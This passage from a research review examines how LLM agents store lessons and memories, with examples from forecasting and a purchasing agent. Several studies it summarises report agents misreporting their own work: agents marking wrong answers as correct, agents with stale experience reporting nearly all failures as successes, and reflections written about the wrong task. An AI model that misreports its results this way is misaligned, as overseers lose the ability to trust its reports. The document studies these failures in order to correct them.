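| Reflexion | 0.150 | 0.203 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| A-Mem | 0.109 | 0.194 | 0.204 | 0.269 |
| Graphiti | 0.134 | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.275 |
| ForecastCompass, no weekly revision | 0.083 | 0.203 | 0.134 | 0.243 |
| ForecastCompass | 0.075 | 0.187 | 0.118 | 0.216 |

ForecastCompass halved GPT-5-mini's score on Prophet Arena, where lower is better, and most of that improvement came before any weekly revision. Chang and colleagues used the first of the four weeks to choose how many times to repeat the revision, so that week isn't an independent test. Excluding it changes little, with scores averaging 0.157 without memory and 0.078 with it. The improvement on FutureX is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.044, compared with 0.056 to 0.092 on Prophet Arena. But it lasted through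 six further weeks of FutureX questions, where scores averaged 0.227 without memory and 0.196 with it.

The analyses made after the outcome were surprisingly poor forecasts. With GPT-5-mini they scored 0.109 on Prophet Arena and 0.197 on FutureX, worse than ForecastCompass scored without the later evidence. An agent that reliably found the outcomes would score close to 0, so these searches must often have missed them. Chang and colleagues warn that looking back "may induce hindsight bias and overconfident probabilities", and they use the analyses only to diagnose errors.

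The lessons in memory still come from those analyses, however. Requiring two events protects against one odd analysis, but not against a hindsight bias that affects all of them. The good scores on later questions suggest that the lessons are useful overall, but don't show which ones are sound. Chang and colleagues list the difficulty of verifying stored memories as a limitation.

### Testing lessons before keeping them

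*ForeDreamer* (2026) also has an Experience Bank, but tests every change to it. A model proposes adding, rewriting or removing a lesson, and the software accepts the change only if scores improve on a small set of resolved questions. On Prophet Arena, the whole system improved Qwen3.5-Flash's Brier score to 0.147, from 0.206 when the model was simply given the full search results. A second part of the system learns better ways to process those results. Without that part, the score was 0.166, so the lessons probably account for much of the gain. GPT-5.4-Nano's score improved less, from 0.208 to 0.184.

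On Prophet Arena, the set used for testing changes has only five questions per subject, so one lucky forecast could get a useless lesson accepted. The reported scores are also somewhat inflated, because they are the best that any of five finalists achieved on the final test questions.

An agent can also write lessons while a question is still open. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Milkyway, a system that returns to each question several times before the question resolves. A separate editor compares the agent's notes from different dates and writes short instructions on what to track, where to look for evidence and when to stay uncertain. On its next visit, the agent gets these instructions but not its earlier predictions.

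In one case, the agent had to predict a figure for migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, and its first answer was 35.20. The editor identified that the agent was using the wrong statistic and recorded where to find the right one. The agent's final answer was 5.24, and the true value was 4.48. Versions with free-form notes or no memory ended at about 27. On one set of 35 questions, GPT-5.4's score (higher is better) rose by 14.0 points between four days and one day before resolution with the edited memory, compared with 6.0 with free-form notes and 0.9 with no memory. On a second set of 28 questions, it rose by 16.9 points with the edited memory and by 7.8 with either free-form notes or no memory.

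Leaving out the old predictions may be part of why this works, since Kumaran and colleagues found that models are more likely to keep an earlier answer when they can see it. But after the last visit, the memory contains good instructions for finding a migration statistic and no record that the agent ever predicted 35.20.

### Weighting and forgetting by usefulness

If a memory keeps every lesson, the bad ones continue to do harm, so Live-Evo lowers the weight of lessons that make forecasts worse. It scores each entry by multiplying its weight by its similarity to the current query. Suppose the similarity is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5. At a weight of 1, the entry scores 0.7 and the agent sees it. If the advice then worsens three forecasts by 0.10 each, the weight falls to 0.7 and the score to 0.49, so the agent no longer sees the entry for queries like this one. The weight changes only when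 the software retrieves the entry, so it can't recover unless a later query matches the entry more closely.

The faded entry still exists. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that the right query can bring such an entry back, which is a problem if a user asked for it to be deleted. Someone auditing the agent, though, benefits from being able to recover it.

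Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a simpler measure that doesn't need a second forecast. For each memory, the software counts the successes and failures among the tasks for which it retrieved that memory. In the simplest version, the "Memory Worth" is

$$\text{MW} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{successes} + \text{failures}}$$

Both counts are necessary, because 80 successes in 100 tasks are much stronger evidence than 8 in 10. In a simulation with 100 memories retrieved at random, the measure's rank correlation with their real usefulness was 0.89 after 10,000 tasks. But when certain memories were retrieved mainly for hard tasks, the correlation fell to about −0.33, so the more useful memories tended to score lower. Useless memories can also get credit for successes when they are retrieved alongside good ones.

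Live-Evo accounts better for question difficulty because both of its forecasts are about the same question. It still gives every retrieved entry the same credit, so a useless entry can get credit when the entries retrieved with it help. A lesson may also gain weight by luck.

### Whether these memories show how often the agent was right

None of these memories contains both the outcome and the probability of every forecast. A hit rate requires all the outcomes, and a Brier score also requires the probabilities.

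| Memory | What it keeps | What a track record would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Live-Evo | Lessons from bad forecasts, with weights | Probabilities, and all the forecasts that went well |
| ForecastCompass | Factors and calibration advice for each type of question | Probabilities, outcomes and the individual questions |
| ForeDreamer | Short lessons with an ID | The same; separate run records contain outcomes |
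| Milkyway | Instructions on what to track and where to look | The agent's predictions, which its rules exclude |

Live-Evo's weights can't substitute for a record of forecasts, because they reflect only how much the advice changed the agent's Brier score. If advice improves an agent's score from 0.60 to 0.50, each weight rises by 0.10. The weights rise by the same amount if the score improves from 0.15 to 0.05, even though the first agent is no better than guessing on a question with two outcomes and the second is very good.

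Suppose the purchasing agent makes forty forecasts in a quarter, each giving a 90% chance of on-time delivery, but only 26 of the orders (65%) arrive on time. Its Brier score, on the usual scale from 0 to 1, is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%.

Under Live-Evo's rule for new entries, the software would look at the worst 30% of the forecasts, which is twelve. All twelve would be misses, since there were fourteen misses in total. If eight of the resulting lessons pass the rerun, the memory will describe eight failures and no successes. That is sensible for a collection of warnings, but an agent that treated the memory as a complete history would conclude that its forecasts always fail.

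Success counts can produce the opposite mistake. One lesson, "check the carrier's tracking page", comes up for twenty routine orders, and nineteen arrive on time. Another, "get written confirmation from new suppliers", comes up for ten orders from new suppliers, and three arrive on time. No lesson comes up for the other ten orders, and four arrive on time. The harness hides lessons with a success rate below 50%, so it hides the one about new suppliers.

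| What the manager looks at | On time | Late | Apparent hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forty forecasts | 26 | 14 | 65% |
| Lessons from the worst forecasts | 0 | 8 | 0% |
| Counts on the lesson that remains | 19 | 1 | 95% |

The tracking lesson may be excellent, and 95% is correct for the orders where it came up. But if the manager takes 95% as the agent's general hit rate, she will think the agent is slightly too cautious when it says 90%, when in fact it is 25 points too confident. If the next order goes to a new supplier, she will skip the 2,000-euro backup, even though at a 30% on-time rate the expected loss from a 7,000-euro delay is 4,900 euros.

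The hidden lesson may even have been the more valuable one. Without written confirmation, perhaps only one of those ten orders would have arrived on time. The lesson's low success rate may reflect only how unreliable new suppliers are. Simsek found this same confusion between difficulty and usefulness in simulation.

### Keeping a log next to the lessons

Among the general-purpose memories Chang and colleagues tested, A-Mem was the most like a forecast log. They had it store the question, reasoning, probabilities and outcome for every resolved forecast. ForecastCompass beat it in all four comparisons, though by only 0.007 on FutureX with GPT-5-mini. So an agent probably forecasts better with distilled lessons than with a few old forecasts pasted into its context.

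That comparison tested only one use of a log, which was showing the agent the past forecasts most similar to the current question. With a complete log, the harness can also calculate rates over all past forecasts. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) gives an example from a system that predicts how changes to an AI agent will affect its results. The forecasting program could also evolve, and a later version read the archived outcomes, calculated how often each task had ended in each result and added these rates to its input. For one change to the agent, this version correctly rated failed tests as the most likely result on a programming task, while the comparison forecast favoured success. This is a single case, but the program could not have calculated those rates from a file of lessons.

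For the purchasing agent, the harness could add a line such as "new suppliers: 10 forecasts at 90%, 3 on time" to the lesson about written confirmation. The agent would then see both the advice and the reason to lower its forecast. Three on-time deliveries out of ten make 90% look doubtful, although ten orders are too few for a precise correction.

Keeping the log would take very little extra work. Live-Evo already needs both probabilities and the outcome to update its weights, so its harness could save them before the update, in one row per question, or 500 rows for the whole ten-week test. Each row should also show which lessons the agent saw and which of the two forecasts the harness had chosen in advance to count. The agent could then rewrite or drop lessons freely, and the manager could still look up all fourteen late deliveries.

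## Lessons from Luck: when chance results become advice

The agent could draw a lesson from any of those fourteen late deliveries, including the ones where it judged well and was unlucky. If Halden delivers nine orders out of ten on time, choosing Halden is a good decision even for the order that comes late. An agent that writes "avoid Halden" after that order shows outcome bias, judging a decision by its result rather than by what was known when it was made.

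Unlike hindsight bias, outcome bias can occur even when the judge knows the exact probabilities. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a doctor's decision to perform a heart bypass on a man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. Students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count. A preregistered replication with 692 people, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), also found the effect.

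### Two tools and one unlucky run

In October 2026 Nakayashiki tested whether language models make this mistake when they write lessons, after registering the design with a public timestamp. The study used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices, each with two interchangeable tools that cost the same. A log recorded how often each tool had worked over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80 to 93% of the time, and the worse one 50 to 70%. The gap was always too wide for one more result to change which tool was better.

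For each task, Nakayashiki scripted four versions of a previous run. The agent had picked the better tool in two versions and the worse tool in the other two, and each choice succeeded once and failed once. The failures were temporary errors, such as an unavailable service, which gave no sign that the tool had become less reliable.

A model then wrote a lesson from the run, following the instructions in *ReasoningBank* (2025), a memory system that distils strategies from successful and failed runs. ReasoningBank has separate instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model must work out why the run failed and how to prevent similar failures.

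Finally, a fresh session of the same model had to choose the first tool for the next run. It received the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory item. The memory item was either the lesson or a comparison, such as an irrelevant fact, the lesson written from the opposite outcome, or a bare order to use the worse tool. The lesson added no new evidence, so a model that relied on the log would always pick the better tool. Eleven models gave 90,084 usable answers.

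### Separating the lesson from the failure

A model may avoid a tool that has just failed even without reading a lesson. To account for this, Nakayashiki used a difference-in-differences analysis. The table shows in how many of 256 tasks Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool when the previous run had used the better one.

| Memory item | Previous run failed | Previous run succeeded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
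| Lesson from that run | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Irrelevant fact | 11 | 2 | 9 |

With an irrelevant fact in memory, a failure led to 9 more wrong choices than a success did, but with the lesson in memory, a failure led to 99 more. The lesson therefore accounts for 90 of those 99, an effect of +0.352 (90 out of 256).

Across all eleven models, sessions that read the lesson from a chance failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% for sessions that read either an irrelevant fact or the lesson written from a success. The average effect was an increase of 11.2 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 12.6). When sessions read the failure lesson but learned that the previous run had succeeded, the rate was only 0.2%. Some of the effect may have come from reading about the failure twice rather than from the advice. Nakayashiki suggests a control that repeats the failure as a plain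 fact, which would settle this.

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in any of the measure's four conditions. After reading a failure lesson, Qwen chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7%, and four others in 10 to 17%. Each model read only its own lessons, so the best models may write better advice or be better at ignoring bad advice.

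### A sensible lesson in the wrong place

In one task, the better backup tool had succeeded in 309 of its last 365 runs and the other in 196. After the better tool failed once, Qwen wrote that when one backup tool fails, the agent should treat the problem as specific to that tool and immediately try the other one in the same run. It added that the agent should not stop until it had a confirmed backup or had run out of options.

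This is good advice for somebody in the middle of a failed backup, but in the next session the model applied it to a new run. It started with the worse tool, which lowered its chance of success from 85% to 54%. It explained that the better tool had just failed and that the stored guidance was to switch. When its memory held an irrelevant fact instead, the same model chose the better tool and cited the log.

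Screening lessons for bad recommendations would not reliably catch such cases. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the worse tool in 67% of its failure lessons but never switched to it. In one of these lessons, it described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Grok 4.7 almost never mentioned the worse tool but switched to it in 10.5% of cases. In one lesson, it warned against choosing a tool from long-run averages alone, which discourages the agent from using the record that would have corrected it.

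Developers who test an agent's memory by planting a bad instruction could also miss the problem. Grok followed the bare instruction to use the worse tool in only 4 of 1,024 cases and Kimi K3 never did, yet both were clearly misled by lessons they had written themselves.

### When a failure might mean a fault

In half the tasks, the log included a statement that there had been no outages and that failures were independent, one-off events. The lesson's effect was +0.042 in these tasks and +0.181 in the others. The two sets contain different tasks, so the comparison is only descriptive, but it suggests that most of the switching happened where the log didn't rule out a broken tool.

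In tasks where the log describes failures as independent, switching is an error. In the other tasks it could be reasonable, but only for an agent that was already quite suspicious of the tool. With the success rates from the backup example, and assuming that a broken tool stays broken and always fails, switching makes sense only if the probability of a fault is above 37% after the failure, which means it must have been at least 8% before. A log of months of stable operation hardly supports that. Agents in sessions with an irrelevant fact also had the same grounds for suspicion, yet they almost never switched.

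For the purchasing agent, the cause of a delay often matters more than the delay itself. If a storm closed the road for a day, the next order is about as safe as before. If Halden has lost one of its two furnaces, the agent should change its forecast at once, even if the last order arrived on time.

### Lucky successes did little harm

When the previous run had used the worse tool and succeeded by luck, the agent chose that tool again in 0.4% of sessions with the lesson, compared with 0.3% of sessions with an irrelevant fact. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. Under the registered rules, this counts as "bounded below 0.10", meaning that the data rule out an average effect as large as ten percentage points.

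The lesson may still have done harm. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant fact. The measure also compares successes with failures, so it would be zero if a lesson did equal harm after both. And in every session, the agent could read in the log that the lucky tool was the worse one. Nobody has tested whether an agent without such a log would be as hard to fool.

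Nakayashiki suggests that the difference comes from ReasoningBank's failure instruction, which presupposes that something about the run needs fixing. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes this plausible. In that study, a model had to propose improvements to an agent's harness when the correct answer was to change nothing. In single proposals, it invented failures and fixed them only when three conditions held together, one of which was an instruction that presupposed failures. But the agent in Nakayashiki's scripted runs gave a reason only when it picked the better tool, and this difference may also have affected the lessons.

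### Two changes to the instruction

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the writing instruction. In one, Nakayashiki added three sentences asking the model to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. This lowered the rate of wrong choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. In the other, Nakayashiki replaced the separate instructions for each outcome with a single instruction for both, and invited the model to write that nothing needed to change if that was the case. The rate fell to 3.1%.

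A change counted as reducing harm only if it lowered both the difference-in-differences and the simpler gap between the lesson and the irrelevant fact, with 95% intervals entirely below zero. Both changes met this criterion when results were averaged across all models, but neither met it for all six models that the lessons had clearly misled.

| Model | Original instruction | Judge the decision | One instruction, no-change option |
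|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

Asking for a judgement of the decision met the criterion for Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The single instruction met it for every model except Mistral. A developer would have to test the wording on the model that will use it.

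A more serious worry is that every failure in the study was meaningless, so the study didn't test whether an instruction to dismiss failures would also stop a model from noticing that a supplier is going bankrupt. Failures are often worth learning from. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), agents did better with lessons from failed runs alone than with lessons from successful runs alone. But lessons stored without their evidence caused the most harm when they came only from failed runs, with regression rates of 9.3% and 9.4% on two benchmarks. Keeping the evidence lets the agent check what a lesson is based on before using it.

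*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes treating each lesson as a hypothesis and testing it on cases just outside its intended range before storing it. That test might well have caught the backup lesson, which was wrong only outside the run where the error occurred. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a more radical design that keeps the raw runs and their outcomes but discards every inferred rule after one use.

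A grader can also judge an agent's reasoning without knowing the outcome. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, examined 150 forecasting runs on 30 questions and found that runs with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them. They then had one model, which didn't know the outcomes, grade a forecasting model's searches, use of evidence and probability updates, and trained the forecasting model on those grades. The better of two versions improved its Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 questions, and from 0.162 to 0.147 on another 126. The second improvement could easily be luck, but the results are some evidence that an agent can learn from criticism of its reasoning before anyone knows how the forecast turned out.

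### Luck in agents that keep learning

Each of Nakayashiki's sessions read one lesson once, but a working agent accumulates lessons. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran web-browsing agents three times in each setting, with the memory system ReasoningBank, with a similar system and with no memory. Memory increased the variation between identical runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks in the programming platform GitLab, the gap between the best and worst run grew from 4.4 to 7.8 percentage points with ReasoningBank. Early random differences lead to different memories, which affect later tasks.

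The order of the tasks mattered too. ReasoningBank improved the average success rate by 1.5 points in the usual order, which starts with easier tasks, but results worsened by 4.5 points when the researchers shuffled the tasks. Wrong grades can't explain this, because the researchers gave the memory the true result of each task. Bad luck is probably only part of the explanation, because some of the lessons recommended programming interfaces that the agents couldn't call, as they could only use a browser.

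### How much one miss should change

Models may overreact to a recent result even without reading a lesson. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on repeated choices between two options. The models chose the option that had paid more in the previous round 78 to 91% of the time, compared with 67% for people. Both models are old and saw a list of individual results. The newer models Nakayashiki tested saw totals and rarely overreacted unless they also read a failure lesson.

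A 90% forecast allows for a miss one time in ten. *Forecasting the trumpocalypse*, an essay on the 2016 US election, uses the term "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy" for calling a forecast wrong because the less likely event happened. A miss can still be informative. Baron and Hershey compare it to drawing a card. You learn about the deck from each draw if you don't know how many red cards it has, but not if you know it's an ordinary deck and you put each card back.

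How much the purchasing agent should learn from a miss depends on how much it already knows. Suppose a share $r$ of its last $n$ forecasts at 90% came true. One more miss lowers that share by

$$r - \frac{rn}{n+1} = \frac{r}{n+1}$$

If 9 of 10 predictions came true, one more miss lowers the success rate from 90% to 82%. If 18 of 20 came true, one more miss lowers it to 86%, and if 90 of 100 did, to 89%. In the backup example, the failure lowered the better tool's success rate by about a quarter of a percentage point.

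The manager may want to know whether the agent is overconfident. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that its 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time, and a 90% chance that they are accurate. A miss is three times as likely if the agent is overconfident (30% against 10%), so one miss triples the odds of overconfidence from 1:9 to 3:9. Her estimate rises from 10% to 25%, which is a reason to keep watching the agent but not to distrust it. Each on-time delivery then multiplies the odds by 7/9, so four or five of them cancel the miss, but an agent that writes lessons only after misses never makes that correction.

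### How many misses it takes

A single miss can't show that a forecaster who states 90% confidence is overconfident, but enough misses can. The table gives the smallest number of misses that an accurate forecaster would reach less than 5% of the time, assuming the outcomes are independent. The last two columns show how often an overconfident forecaster would reach that number.

| Forecasts at 90% | Expected misses | Misses needed | Chance of reaching it if 80% come true | Chance of reaching it if 70% come true |
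|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 12% | 35% |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 37% | 76% |
| 40 | 4 | 8 | 56% | 94% |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 87% | over 99% |

The agent with fourteen late deliveries out of forty is clearly overconfident. Two misses out of ten forecasts at 90% would show very little, since an accurate forecaster has at least two about a quarter of the time. ForecastCompass's rule that a pattern must appear in at least two events is weak protection against luck, because an accurate agent that makes twenty forecasts at 90% has a 61% chance of at least two misses.

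Small differences between forecasters take much longer to detect. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 89%. This forecaster needed 25 elections to have a 95% chance of a better record than a rival who always says 70%, and 123 elections against one who always says 80%. At one election every four years, 123 elections take 492 years. A company that places ten orders a week would have 123 results in about three months. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that a forecaster whose true Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's needs about 350 resolved questions to show it reliably, and roughly four times as many if the advantage is 0.01.

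All these numbers apply only when each result is a separate piece of evidence. Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for results that are correlated within a period. If forty deliveries pass through the same port in one month and the correlation between any two is 0.2, the manager can learn only about as much from them as from four or five independent deliveries.

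## Memory reward inflation: when an agent grades its own past

Counting misses only helps if they are logged as misses. Many agents grade their own work, and a wrong grade is especially harmful in a memory store because the agent later acts on it. If the purchasing agent records Halden's 3,100 bearings as a successful delivery, an entry that should be a warning about Halden becomes an example of relying on Halden successfully.

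*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that learn from their own graded answers. After finishing a task, the agent grades its answer without knowing the right one, and stores the task, answer and grade together as an "episode". On later tasks it retrieves similar episodes and treats them as precedents. The model's weights never change, so the grades take the place of the rewards used in training.

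For episode $i$, let $r_i$ be the agent's grade for its own answer and $U_i$ the truth, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The inflation is $b_i = r_i - U_i$. When three models answered factual questions and graded themselves, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The researchers didn't establish the truth in exactly the same way for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Haiku did worse on one set of 300 episodes, where it marked 144 answers as correct and only 15 of those were.

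### More retrieval and more trust

Some memory systems prefer episodes with high grades. In the version that Asadolahi and colleagues analyse, the chance of retrieving an episode with stored grade $Q_i$ is proportional to $e^{Q_i/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ sets how strongly the system favours high grades. Suppose the store holds $W$ wrong episodes and $R$ right ones. The right ones have grade 1, and the wrong ones have grade $b$, which would be 0 under honest grading. The share of retrievals that go to wrong episodes is

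$$\frac{W e^{b/T}}{W e^{b/T} + R e^{1/T}}$$

Suppose an agent has 10 wrong episodes and 90 right ones, and chooses among them at a temperature of 0.5. With honest grades, wrong episodes make up 10 / (10 + 90 × 7.39), or 1.5%, of those chosen. If the wrong episodes have a grade of 0.8, their share is 49.5 / (49.5 + 665), or 6.9%, which is 4.7 times as high. Inflation can multiply the share by at most $e^{b/T}$, here 4.95, and the increase approaches that limit when errors are rare. Choosing at random would give 10%, so inflated grades are still better than none, but the inflation removes almost two thirds of the benefit of honest grading.

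Inflated grades can do harm even when an agent retrieves episodes by similarity alone. If the agent can see the grades, it will probably rely more on answers marked right. Suppose it copies 10% of the retrieved answers marked wrong and 60% of those marked right. Marking a wrong answer as right then makes the agent six times as likely to copy it once it is retrieved. If the system also ranks episodes by grade, the wrong answer is more likely to be retrieved too, and the two factors multiply.

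### Correcting the grades of database queries

Asadolahi and colleagues tested the effect of trust using BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, the agent saw the four most similar earlier episodes with their grades, wrote a query, graded it and stored the result. The agent passed 90% of the correct queries, but also 76% of the wrong ones.

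Their correction, LUCID, lowered the grades of suspicious episodes from 1 to 0 and changed nothing else. It flagged queries that crashed, timed out, gave different results when run twice, or returned nothing for a question that should have had an answer. It also flagged queries that filtered on a name missing from the question, since the agent had probably copied the name from another episode. None of these checks requires knowing the right answer. About 90% of the flagged episodes were wrong, compared with 46% of all episodes.

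| Agent | Correct, first run | Correct, second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with corrections | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Self-graded memory was slightly better than no memory, and correcting the grades helped more than adding the memory had. In the first run, though, the benefit of the correction was only just distinguishable from zero. The flags missed many wrong episodes, but flags can still help on average if more than half of them are right, assuming that lowering a good episode's grade does as much harm as lowering a bad one's does good.

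The paper also argues that the errors compound, because wrong episodes cause new errors, which the lenient grader also lets into memory. The agent failed on 61% of questions when all the episodes it retrieved were trusted but wrong, and on 32% when none were. From these figures, a model of the feedback loop predicts that 45% of the trusted episodes will end up wrong. The same model without feedback predicts 28%. The actual share was 42%.

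This match is weaker evidence than it looks. The agent without memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If the same grader had marked its answers, about 43% of those it passed would have been wrong, even without feedback from memory. The questions that retrieve wrong episodes may also be the ones this agent finds hard, although the relation held at each of three difficulty levels, which partly answers that worry. Lowering the inflated grades improved the results, which is better evidence that they do harm.

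### Why a stronger grader may not help

One possible remedy is to have a better model regrade the episodes. Asadolahi and colleagues tried several checkers on Haiku's factual answers and measured how strongly each checker's verdicts correlated with the truth and how strongly its errors correlated with Haiku's inflation. For a checker to be useful, the first correlation must be high and the second must be near zero, a property they call error independence. They then used each checker to correct the stored grades, whose correlation with the truth had been 0.22.

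| Checker | Verdicts and truth | Errors and Haiku's inflation | Grades and truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering again several times | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

If two models have learned the same false claim, the second will judge the first one's wrong answer plausible, but retrieved evidence can contradict both. When all three GPT-5.4 models agreed on these episodes, they were right only 21% of the time.

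The effect of shared errors can be calculated. Suppose the correction moves every grade part of the way towards the checker's verdict. Let $\beta$ be the average increase in the checker's error for each unit of the original inflation, and let $v$ be the variance of the rest of its error, divided by the variance of the inflation. For $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the best correction of this kind removes the following share of the inflation's variance:

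$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{(1-\beta)^2 + v}$$

With $v = 0.5$, a checker whose errors are unrelated to the inflation removes 67% of the variance. If $\beta$ is 0.7, it removes only 15%, and if $\beta$ is 1 or more, any correction makes things worse. Lowering all high grades by a fixed amount doesn't help either, because right and wrong episodes that had the same grade would still have the same grade.

Adding more graders runs into the same problem. If the errors of $n$ graders have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel contains about as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all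 nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong.

Stronger models can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were about 92% accurate at picking the better of two answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled the number of independent judges it was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a checker also needs to be accurate, and weak models mostly add independence. A majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models from different companies.

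If three models read Halden's email about the bearings, "Your order has been delivered", they could easily all mark the forecast as a success. The warehouse register, which shows 3,100 accepted units, is better evidence than all three opinions.

### Agents imitate what they retrieve

Wrong grades matter more because agents tend to imitate old episodes, as Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. They tested an agent that queries health records, one that plans driving routes and one that identifies network attacks, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model. Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples and then followed one of four rules for storing its own work.

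| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| What matched the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new. Storing only what a language model approved nearly doubled the success rate on health records but lowered it for driving. To check whether stored errors were responsible, the researchers replaced the outputs in the driving agent's retrieved examples with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and the improvement grew over time for agents that had stored everything or relied on the model's approval.

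Whether deleting unhelpful memories improves performance also depends on the grader. When Xiong and colleagues graded results against the true answers and removed examples that had led to poor results, success at identifying attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. With the language model's grades, the same rule lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1%. Live-Evo's usefulness weights avoid this problem only if their Brier scores use correct outcomes.

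Even an accurate grade can go out of date. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, let six newer models complete a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then changed the service without telling them. In one case, a field called "attendees" became "guests". An agent with experience of the old version still filled in "attendees", although the new name was visible to it, and reported success. The service had accepted the request but stored a meeting with no participants.

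When the documentation didn't explain what certain values meant, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, those with current experience in all of them, and those with outdated experience in 23%. Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 46% of tasks, and they reported 347 of 348 failures as successes. Announcing that the service had changed raised their success rate only to 50%. Telling them to read back what the service had stored raised it to 91%, and from 23% to 69% where the documentation was incomplete, but required more than twice as many model calls. Reading back works because the stored meeting shows the mistake whatever the agent believes about the field.

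Similarly, nine on-time deliveries, even if graded correctly, are a poor guide to the next one if they came before Halden lost a furnace.

### Reflections about the wrong task

An agent can also store a false account of a failure. Reflexion agents write a reflection after each failed attempt and read it before the next. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined old logs of a Reflexion agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo in a simulated household. They selected 16 tasks where at least half of the later reflections nearly repeated earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on these tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

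These are the worst cases from 134 tasks, and a result as extreme as zero out of 121 could also come from a mismatch between the logs and the task files. The researchers also reran the 16 tasks without memory. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, compared with seven and eight attempts in the original logs, but didn't solve the other 14 within ten attempts. This suggests that false reflections held the agent back on a few tasks, while most were too hard for it anyway.

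Next, Dixit and colleagues had a program extract the failed actions from the log and put them in the prompt for the reflection. Now 86% of reflections named the right object. The new prompt also restated the task and asked for exact object names, so the extracted failures may explain only part of the improvement. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o mini named the right object in all its reflections even without this help, but solved only two.

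The equivalent for forecasts is to have the harness copy the facts of a miss into the log before the agent explains it. An entry such as "3,100 of 4,000 units accepted by the deadline" leaves the agent less room for invention than "failed" alone.

### Linking lessons to their evidence

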